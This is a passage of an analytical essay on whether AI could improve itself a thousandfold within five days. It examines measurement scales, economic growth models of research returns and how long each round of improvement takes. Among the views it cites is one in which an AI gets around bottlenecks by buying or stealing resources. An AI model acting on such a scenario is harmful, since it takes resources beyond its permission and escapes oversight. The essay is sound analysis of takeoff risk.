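| 24 | 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

The Elo lead rises in a straight line, the last column rises exponentially, and the share of points levels off. All three describe the same games, so someone could truthfully report steady progress, a thousandfold improvement, or a slowdown.

Felten had used the straight line as an argument against Good in the previous post of his series for Princeton CITP. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially, but computers' Elo ratings had risen only linearly. He suggested that designing machines may be like chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its performance as a designer. In his formula, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time *T*, it reaches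 roughly *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth, so there is no explosion. He admitted that nobody can be sure machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible and thought that believers in an explosion had the burden of proof.

Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. Felten accepted that changing the scale can turn any straight line into an exponential, and that the two versions make identical predictions. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of players evenly, 200 points apart. Another reader replied that we can only rank players from worse to better, so any number we attach is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but he thought the error rate was a natural measure for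 other tasks, such as recognising images.

Ord, who does not name Felten, answers this kind of argument by looking at where Elo ratings come from. They are logarithms of Bradley-Terry strengths, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Strength has a true zero, at which a player always loses. The same progress in chess programs can therefore be described as linear in Elo or exponential in strength, and Ord says it is unclear which description is right.

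I find Ord's reply convincing against the formula, because the formula gives opposite impressions on the two scales.

If Felten's "intelligence" is a number like an Elo rating, the underlying strength is the exponential of *T* log *T*, which equals *T* raised to the power *T*. That grows faster than any ordinary exponential, even though the machines and the dates are the same. By Stevens's rules, taking the logarithm of intelligence also requires a ratio scale, which we don't have for intelligence. These problems don't refute Felten's doubt about Good's "unquestionably". Settling it would require measuring how much sooner a better machine finishes designing its successor, and time does have a ratio scale.

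Ord also found a distinction that does not depend on this choice of scale. Some mathematical models have what he calls singular growth, which passes every finite level before a fixed date. If a quantity does that, so does its logarithm. Neither *T* log *T* nor *T* to the power *T* is singular, since both are finite on every date. So two people who disagree about whether to use Elo or strength can disagree about whether growth is exponential, but not about whether it is singular. (Whether it is depends mainly, in Ord's analysis, on the generation time.)

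Chess also has a ceiling. Felten cited research that put perfect play at a rating of around 3,600. The best programs were then rated roughly 3,400 to 3,500, and he expected progress to level off within a few years on either scale. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, the top programs now make so few errors that tournaments start their games from unbalanced positions to avoid repeated draws.

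The same essay shows that the strength scale's method for chess can be applied to any exam by treating each question as an opponent. On a mathematics exam, a model that gets half the answers right has odds of 1 to 1, and one that gets 99.9 percent right has odds of about 1,000 to 1. These odds are only for answering those questions. Nobody knows how they translate into mathematical ability, so they wouldn't support a publicist's claim that the second model is a thousand times as good at mathematics.

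### When a measure becomes infinite

A measure can even go to infinity while the ability behind it improves only a little. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. An AI that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails on average once in every 100 tasks. At 99.999 percent, it fails once in every 100,000. The mean time between failures has grown a thousandfold, but the success rate has risen by less than one percentage point. At 100 percent, the AI never fails, and the mean time between failures is infinite.

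Ord compares this with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates. In the same way, the infinite time between failures comes from the choice of measure, since on the other measure the AI reaches 100 percent.

This matters for one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take over each task in a set, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures:

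P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

An AI with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, even though minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice as long as one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, that update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The essay acknowledges that this example may be unfair, because the uncertainty is large at the top of the range and the jump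 is much smaller when the horizon is measured at 80 percent success instead of 50.

The essay also compares the horizon with the share of tasks that each model completes. Each doubling of the horizon goes with a rise of about six percentage points in that share, so a thousandfold longer horizon, which is about ten doublings, corresponds to a rise of some 60 points. The essay's explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, a steady gain in ability produces an exponential gain in minutes, much as a steady rise in Elo produces an exponential rise in the odds of winning. One can also argue that minutes are the right measure, because employers pay for time.

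Ord's warning about infinity also applies to time horizons. An AI with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, whatever their length. But it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another AI could be far better at harder problems of the same kind.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has no true zero. It combines the results of around 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit the results. The zero and the unit are conventions, so Epoch could move GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150 by changing the scale. A model that scored 300 would therefore not be twice as capable as GPT-5.

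The Epoch index is at best an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal gains. Whether they do depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to convert test scores into capability. Other curves could fit the results about as well and would space the models differently. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* treats this as a fairly minor problem, since the broad trend would look much the same. The paper's larger concern is that people design new benchmarks to tell the latest models apart, so a change in the trend may come from the tests instead of the models. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) argues that some scales fall between ordinal and interval, and the Epoch index seems a good candidate.

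### Which readings leave the story meaningful

If "a thousand times as intelligent" in the reference story refers to IQ, the Epoch index or the quality of thought, it means nothing more definite than "much smarter". The AI may still be far smarter than any person on day 5, but the multipliers add nothing to that claim, and the doubling every 11 to 14 hours has no definite meaning either.

The story makes sense as a claim about speed, copies, software efficiency or research output. The first three are nearly equivalent, since the chips are more or less fixed. On day 5, the chips that ran one human-level researcher on day 0 can run a thousand, or one that thinks a thousand times as fast. The claim about research output is much stronger, because the AI would have to make nearly three years of progress in a day, including all the experiments.

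These two claims could differ greatly. Aschenbrenner expected a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress about tenfold. If the same relationship held for smaller increases, a thousandfold increase in effort would speed up progress only about threefold. Two storytellers could then both be right about the same AI on the same day if one said "a thousand times" and the other said "three times".

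Neither number shows whether the AI can understand things that no human could. To reach that point, some of its research has to improve the quality of its thinking, not just reduce the computation it needs. A storyteller who wants to claim this can, instead of giving a multiplier, name something the AI can do on day 5 that it could not have done on day 0 with any amount of time.

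## How much each improvement must help with the next

If "improvement" in the story means software efficiency, each gain leaves the AI with more capacity for research. Progress speeds up if that extra capacity more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding the next gain.

Bostrom expressed this balance as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the AI more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. The formula is true by definition, so forecasting with it requires assumptions about how the two quantities change as the AI improves.

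If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, the AI gains the same amount of intelligence every month. If the AI takes over the research and its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. Growth can be faster than that only if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom considered a case where an AI that is twice as intelligent needs only half as much effort for the next unit. In this model, according to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures assume that human engineers keep up a constant effort, which alone would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months, and that the AI matches that effort at the start. Even with such generous assumptions, the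 thousandfold gain takes about 110 times as long as in the reference story.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, imagines a series of AIs in which each designs the next. Under his proportionality thesis, every AI can beat its designer by the same ratio, so the series eventually passes any level. At 10 percent per generation, a thousandfold gain takes 73 generations. Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also lists ways it might fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, the gains may dwindle (his example is 10, 5 and 2.5 percent), or a more intelligent system may not be a better designer.

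Chalmers thinks a 10 percent gain would, if anything, lead to a next gain of more than 10 percent, because small differences in design ability among humans seem to have had large effects. His example is Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy ideas were still there to find, can't show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

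The second objection is easier to answer. Chalmers shows that his argument works without any notion of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps an AI create systems with more of that ability. The first objection stands, since one example can't establish a rule for 73 generations. The thesis also includes no timescale. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would follow within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

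### The growth model

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the feedback with imaginary AI researchers who write papers. At first, a single AI writes one paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

In one version, the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two AIs need three months for the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. In the other version, the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, so they last one and a half months and a little over one month. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

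Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before. The AIs writing the papers get cheaper to run but never get smarter.

Economists express the same balance in an equation, which Ord traces to a 1995 theory of economic growth by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
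- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of that labour, which sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, is the power that represents the stepping-on-toes effect. The lower it is, the less each extra researcher adds.
- β (beta) measures the "fishing-out" effect, which is how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. It is greater than 0.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model is always slower than exponential. In Jones's theory, a growing population makes up for the increasing difficulty. AI changes this, because once AI does all the research, better software is itself more labour. If C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, then L = C · A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

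growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, only the last factor can change. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up by itself. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

The returns parameter, *r*, is λ divided by β, so progress speeds up when *r* is above 1. If research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of the input. This holds even before AI does any research, so *r* can be estimated from the record of human researchers.

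Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of *r* put the tipping point at 1, but they differ elsewhere. When λ is 1, an *r* of 3 in Eth and Davidson's sense is about 1.67 in Ord's, and Ord's *r* is always below 2.

If λ is 1, then β is 1/*r*, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Adding up the doublings gives the time to a thousandfold gain:

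time to a thousandfold gain / time of the first doubling = (1 − 1000^(−x)) / (1 − 2^(−x)), where x = 1 − 1/*r*

The formula doesn't work when *r* is exactly 1. In that case the answer is the number of doublings in a thousandfold gain, which is about ten.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to a thousandfold gain, in first doublings | Longest first doubling that allows it in five days |
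|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 | 2.3 hours |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 hours |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 19 hours |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 | 35 hours |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 45 hours |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.0 | 60 hours |

The last row is the limit as β approaches 0, where ideas never get harder to find and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds twice the length of the first doubling. Bostrom assumes this in his example, because constant human effort there would double the AI's intelligence every 18 months forever.

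The returns therefore matter less than one might expect. Once *r* is above 1, raising it further can shorten the time to a thousandfold gain by a factor of five at most, while a faster start can shorten it without limit. Eth and Davidson consider an AI whose first doubling takes one month with an *r* of 3, and another whose first doubling takes three days with an *r* of 0.9. The first is an explosion and the second a fizzle, yet the first needs about 81 days for a thousandfold gain and the second only about 43. The first AI overtakes the second only after both have passed the level where the reference story ends.

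A λ below 1 brings the rows closer together. As Eth and Davidson note, duplicated work means that a high *r* speeds up progress less and a low *r* slows it less. A lower λ also raises the minimum time needed. If λ were 0.5, a thousandfold gain would take at least 3.3 times as long as the first doubling, however large *r* was.

### Fitting the reference story

The reference story has a tenfold gain on day 2 and a thousandfold gain on day 5. A thousandfold gain is three tenfold gains in a row, and in the growth model each tenfold gain takes the same fraction of the time of the one before. Call that fraction u. The first takes 2 days, the second 2u and the third 2u², and together they take 5 days:

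2 + 2u + 2u² = 5

The solution is u = 0.823. The second tenfold gain takes about 1.65 days and the third about 1.35. The first doubling takes about 15 hours and the tenth about nine. If λ is 1, this value of u corresponds to an *r* of only about 1.09.

This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- "Times as intelligent" means times the software efficiency.
- From day 0, the AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips.
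- Neither *r* nor λ changes over the ten doublings.
- Improvements take effect at once, without waiting for a training run or an experiment.

The good fit is no evidence that the model is right, because the story has only two data points, which are enough to fix the two unknowns. The value of *r* also depends on the storyteller's choice of dates and on λ. If the thousandfold gain came on day 4 instead of day 5, *r* would be 1.26, and if it came on day 6, *r* would be exactly 1. With the original dates and a λ of 0.5, *r* would be 1.2.

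The starting speed hardly depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. As long as the AI makes its tenfold gain by day 2 and progress doesn't slow down, the first doubling takes between 14 and 27 hours.

That is far faster than progress today. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about twice a year, a fourfold gain. They suggest that counting new abilities as well might raise this to four doublings, a sixteenfold gain, but stress that both figures are very rough. Some fields have been slower. OpenAI found that image-recognition programs in 2017 needed one-eighteenth of the computing power that 2012 programs needed for the same results, which is a doubling about every 15 months. Aschenbrenner estimated a threefold gain a year. The next table compares several yearly rates, including sixfold as a middle case, with a first doubling that takes about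 15 hours.

| Yearly gain in software | Doubling time | How many times faster the reference story starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 360 |
| 4 times | 6 months | 280 |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 220 |
| 16 times | 3 months | 140 |

So the story depends most on its starting speed. If the AI started at today's threefold pace, with the same *r* of 1.09, the thousandfold gain would take almost five years. If the first doubling took one month, as Eth and Davidson assume for illustration, the full gain would take nearly eight months. No value of *r* could shorten that to five days, because the gain would still take at least twice as long as the first doubling, or two months.

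One possible source of extra speed is the number of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson expect that companies could soon run vastly more of them than there are leading human AI researchers today. If λ is 1, starting 360 times faster than today takes 360 times as much research labour, which is easy to imagine, but if λ is 0.5, it takes about 130,000 times as much. Eth and Davidson guess that the added labour might make progress only three to six times faster, cutting the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. Aschenbrenner's guess was not much higher, at ten times.

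Some of the 360-times speedup could come before day 0, since AI that can do most of the research will already help with it. But that doesn't make the story easier to defend, because if AI research were already going, say, 100 times faster than today just before day 0, people would have seen an intelligence explosion before the story began.

### The dispute over returns

An *r* of 1.09 is a bigger requirement than it may look, because it is above the tipping point, and people have argued for years over whether AI research would reach that point. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question in 2008, long before anyone had useful data on AI research.

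The argument for low returns, and so for an "intelligence fizzle", is that many problems have so many possible solutions that extra work gets a program only slightly further. In Yudkowsky's formula, an AI that puts in an amount of work *w* gets back only the logarithm of *w*. With natural logarithms, an AI that starts with 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units. If it adds these to its effort and tries again, it gains 6.915, and further rounds of recursive self-improvement make practically no difference.

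Yudkowsky doubts that minds become exponentially harder to improve, and his main evidence is human evolution. If they did, natural selection should have needed far longer for each further step, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In a footnote, he calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified" but says that a more careful analysis comes to roughly the same conclusion.

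The comparison counts against the logarithm because it suggests that some route from an ape's mind to a human one did not get drastically harder along the way. But we can't turn it into a value of β without knowing whether the two steps were equally large, and nobody has a scale for that. Our ancestry may also be an unusually easy case, since we belong to the lineage in which these steps succeeded. And because evolution took its steps over enormous spans of time, it can only be evidence about the returns, not about a 15-hour start.

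Yudkowsky's other argument is that an AI could improve its own mind in ways that humans could not. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, and people used the gains to make further discoveries. But they could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic procedures by which their brains work. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours has been.

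In the growth model, this is the step from a separate L to L = C · A. It is the best argument for expecting a change, because it shows that the AI would have a feedback loop that humans lack. By itself, it doesn't show that the loop is strong enough, because β could still be larger than λ.

The opposing case rests on economic history. Yudkowsky attributes it to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed his summary. The world economy is full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, yet for many decades it has grown roughly exponentially, without dying out or exploding. On this view, it should not matter whether the agents are made of carbon or silicon. Innovation is also spread over billions of people, and no single agent contributes more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science, so the first human-level AI would be one more contributor.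 AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy, and Hanson expected the economy eventually to double in between a month and a year.

If software efficiency doubled every month without speeding up further, it would take ten months to rise about a thousandfold, which is very fast by ordinary standards. So the two sides disagree less about whether the change would be fast than about whether one AI project could outpace all the others within days.

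The claim about single agents has held up less well than the claim about growth. One AI system may be a small contributor, but a company that can run millions of copies of it is not. Those copies should also be compared with the number of AI researchers, which is far smaller than the world's population.

Whether history shows steady exponential growth depends on how far back one looks. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population grew faster as it got larger. More people came up with more ideas, which made it possible to feed a larger population. This loop resembles the one in the growth model, and it sped up for a very long time.

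The acceleration in world population growth eventually stopped. Thorstad cites a well-known model from 1960 that extended the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad argues from this example that accelerating growth in the past doesn't justify assuming that it will continue over many more orders of magnitude. The example is a fair warning against extending curves, but it also shows that accelerating growth can continue for a long time before it ends.

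Thorstad examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low. Bostrom suggested that engineers might simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain so that it runs faster, or give an AI more hardware or more to read, up to the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason why they should be large and lasting enough to cause an explosion. He points out that humanity has had the Library of Congress for a long time, and the benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight in software might be enough, or that AI might reach a threshold of general reasoning from which it could improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions only restate the hope they are meant to support.

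Thorstad's most serious charge is that Bostrom misread history. Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance assumes that computing capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant research effort. But Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Progress has become harder in other fields too. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. AI that replaced human researchers would still face the harder problems that are left.

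This refutes the assumption that ideas never get harder to find, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. The figures for chips suggest the opposite. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. The industry therefore got around five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, which would be an *r* of about 5. That figure is for hardware, and software research may have quite different returns. But it shows that ideas can become much harder to find while returns stay far above the tipping point. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include this growing difficulty.

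He also gives an argument for lower returns. Since 1972 the number of transistors on the best chips has grown 33-million-fold, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. As with Felten's chess programs, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If intelligence grows that slowly with its inputs, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency might make an AI only somewhat better at research.

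Part of the argument depends on the choice of scale, as the chess ratings showed. Chalmers concedes that if his thesis is true on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as a logarithmic one. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to the AI's research capacity as running twice as many copies would. This definition makes their model coherent, but it also makes the growth it describes less momentous. Thorstad can fairly ask why an AI with a thousand times the software, defined this way, should have the extraordinary powers that storytellers give it.

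Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to all of these models. If nine-tenths of a process can go as fast as anyone likes and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For a thousandfold speed-up, no more than a thousandth of the original work can be stuck at its old speed. Yudkowsky answers that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle. It might buy what it lacks, steal it, or rearrange the work so that it needs less. That is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but finding ways around them also takes time, and there is very little time for that in five days.

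Thorstad's argument that high returns can't last is weaker, at least against this story. He is arguing against an AI as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse, and he allows that falling research productivity may not threaten a process that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency is about six years of progress at today's rate of threefold a year, or about four years at sixfold a year. That is further than Thorstad's phrase suggests, but it doesn't require returns to stay high forever.

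Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall, because signals can travel only so fast inside a chip and a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. They don't claim to know how far those limits are above the first human-level AI, and they think *r* could drop well before an AI gets near them.

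## How long one round of improvement takes

The growth model has no delays, so an improved AI starts on the next improvement at once. In practice, somebody has to find each improvement, build it and put it to work, and the time this takes can matter more than the size of the gain.

An early argument concerns AI researchers that run on the chips they are improving. Yudkowsky gave a short version in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. Its premise is that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs reach human level and take over the research, their first doubling would take two years. They would then think twice as fast, so they would finish the next two years of research in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the AIs would pass every finite speed before four years were over.

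This is a speed explosion, since the AIs don't have to get smarter, but Chalmers notes that an intelligence explosion could accompany it. If each generation of AIs is 10 percent more intelligent as well as twice as fast, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the same four years.

The series does contain a cascade as fast as the reference story's, but it starts nearly four years after day 0. After each doubling, the time left in the series is four years divided by the AIs' speed, so about five days are left once they run some 290 times as fast as they did at human level. Within those five days they become a thousand times faster still. The first doubling, which the reference story fits into day 0, takes two years.

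Chalmers and Ord both trace the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose own timetable was much slower. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected that it would take about ten years to get from one human-level machine to ten thousand of them, which he thought would roughly match the world's computer scientists. From that point he used two equations:

dc/dt = R · x  and  d(ln x)/dt = A · c

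Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, which starts at 1; x is the computing power a dollar buys; and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. A sets the pace so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. As computing gets cheaper, each dollar pays for more AI researchers, who lower the cost further.

In this model c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. For an R of 0.1, which he priced at ten million dollars a year, he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Adding the ten years before gives a takeoff of about two decades.

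Yudkowsky's 1996 essay now carries the label "obsolete". He returned to the series in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), this time with a doubling every 18 months, to explain what a strong feedback loop is. He asked what would happen if someone gave the engineers at Intel, the chip maker, computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that their next doubling might take 17 months instead of 18, because computers were not what held them back. If the engineers were themselves emulated brains running on Intel's chips, new chips that were 64 times as fast would make progress 64 times as fast. (One reader objected that Intel could not simulate its new designs on old computers, so the existing feedback was stronger than Yudkowsky thought.)

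In the same essay he imagined that chip progress stalls for ten years before somebody finds a way forward. The emulated engineers would still need ten years of their own time to find it, but at 256 times human speed, those ten years would pass in two weeks.

The scenario works only because Yudkowsky assumed that the engineers' robots and sensors speed up along with their minds. A factory still running at its old speed would delay them as long as before. He wrote that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and left out the interesting part of the problem, which is what smarter minds could do.

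The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this rapid progress in chips the argument needs. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he treated computing power as a function of accumulated knowledge, which the computers themselves produce. If power rises exponentially with knowledge, growth is singular, meaning it becomes infinite in a finite time. To his surprise, this still happens if power rises only as the square of knowledge. If power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential.

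Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec looked for the exact border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. A quantity *x* that grows at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*) follows a double exponential, which is very fast but finite on every date. Squaring the factor in brackets, a small change to the equation, is enough to make *x* reach infinity in finite time.

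### Progress in steps

Ord argues that these smooth equations leave out an important delay. An AI works on a better version of itself, and nothing about the AI changes until that version is ready, so it improves in steps. He compares this to audio feedback when a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the feedback gets louder in steps of a tenth of a second. Those steps are too short to notice, but a round of AI improvement can last months or years.

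Ord writes A_n for the AI's ability after *n* rounds and T_n for the generation time of round *n*. The gain in that round is ΔA_n. He proves that growth is singular if and only if two things are true:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

The AI must be able to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before a fixed date, and the gains from those rounds must add up to more than any finite amount.

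If the generation times add up to infinity, the AI completes only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite gain, so its ability on that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, its ability stays below a fixed level however many rounds it completes. So growth can be singular only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. When both conditions hold, the AI completes infinitely many rounds before a fixed date, and its ability exceeds every finite level by then.

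It follows that no gain per round, however large, can make up for rounds that stay too long. If every round takes a month, growth is never singular, even if each gain dwarfs the one before. Ord gives two examples near the border:

- One AI's rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on of some unit of time. Each round multiplies its ability A by 2^A. The generation times add up to infinity, so growth is not singular.
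- Another AI's rounds shrink very slightly faster, with round *n* taking 1/*n*^1.01 units. Each round adds only 1/*n* to its ability. The generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, so growth is singular.

Suppose that both AIs start with an ability of 1 and that time is measured in months. The ability of the AI without singular growth rises from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048, so it grows more than a thousandfold in less than two months. The AI with singular growth takes more than eight years to get that far. Knowing whether an AI's growth is singular is therefore very little help in predicting how soon it will reach any particular level.

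Generation time, the length of one round of improvement, is easy to confuse with doubling time. Doubling time also depends on how much the AI gains in each round, so a one-second round that doubles ability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. If every round takes a month and the gains are twofold, fourfold, sixteenfold and so on, the doubling time falls from a month to two weeks to one week, and keeps falling towards zero. But the AI still completes only twelve rounds a year, so its ability doesn't become infinite in a finite time.

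In another of Ord's examples, some measure of intelligence grows 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third, and so on. In the growth model, rising growth rates always mean singular growth, but this pattern never becomes singular. The measure would still pass a thousand times its starting value in month 14. Ord points out that both of his conditions concern the whole endless series, so no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will be singular.

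### Rounds that fit into five days

The reference story gives doubling times of 14 and then 11 hours, but no generation time. Many combinations of round length and gain would fit:

| Length of each round | Rounds in five days | Gain needed in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7,200 | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 120 | 6% |
| 6 hours | 20 | 41% |
| 12 hours | 10 | 2 times |
| 1 day | 5 | 4 times |
| 2.5 days | 2 | 32 times |
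| 1 month | None | Impossible |

The story doesn't require rounds to get shorter. If each round took exactly a day, the AI would improve about 3.2-fold in each of the first two rounds and 4.6-fold in each of the last three. The story doesn't require singular growth either, because it stops at a thousandfold, after a finite number of rounds. Ord's doubts about singular growth therefore don't count against the story, but any reason to think that rounds take weeks does.

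An AI that thinks fast can find a possible improvement sooner, but testing is harder to speed up, and small gains can need a lot of it. If the AI rewrites some code so that it runs 6 percent faster, timing the code will confirm the gain. If it changes its training and its success rate on some kind of task goes from 50 to 53 percent, it needs several thousand test tasks to be reasonably sure that the gain wasn't luck. An AI that completed a round every hour would have to run all those tests within the hour, as well as make the change.

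### How long the existing loops take

An AI can improve its successors in several ways, and Ord puts the time for one round at anywhere from seconds to decades.

The quickest way to improve an AI system is to change only the software around the model. This software, called the *scaffold* or *harness*, includes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use and the programs that link several copies together. A model can write a new scaffold in seconds. But Ord expects that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffold would make some improvements and then run out, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If rounds take an hour, the reference story requires 120 successive gains of 6 percent, which scaffolds alone seem very unlikely to supply.

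Fine-tuning is extra training that sharpens a model's particular skills or adjusts its behaviour. Eth and Davidson describe it as much shorter than the main training phase. It fits the story better than scaffolding does because its gains become part of the model. But fine-tuning has traditionally worked on abilities the model already had from the main phase, which limits how much repeated fine-tuning can improve the model.

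Reinforcement learning can improve the model further by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding whatever led to success. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson saw signs that the fine-tuning phase, which includes this kind of training, was becoming both longer and more important for new abilities. So as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, each round of improvement takes longer. The length of a round also depends on how long the tasks take. An AI that learns from day-long research projects has to wait a day for its first result. Reinforcement learning also still works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

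Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text and acquires most of its general ability. Eth and Davidson say this takes several months in large data centres for the most powerful systems. Ord, writing in August 2026, still estimates that designing better pretraining takes months. A better pretraining method can improve almost everything the model does, so this loop could raise ability much further than the shorter ones. But a single pretraining run would take longer than the five days in the reference story.

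Improving hardware takes longer still. AI could design better chips for existing factories, but a factory would then have to make them, and Ord notes practical limits on how quickly that can happen. AI could also improve the factories. Ord's example of a round that takes decades is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. Chip research therefore can't contribute to a takeoff that lasts five days, however high its returns.

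The fast loops therefore tend to stop producing gains early, while those that could produce large gains take months or years. A defender of the story could reply that the AI would run all the loops at once. It might go through hundreds of new scaffolds and fine-tuned versions while a pretraining run that began months earlier finishes on day 2.

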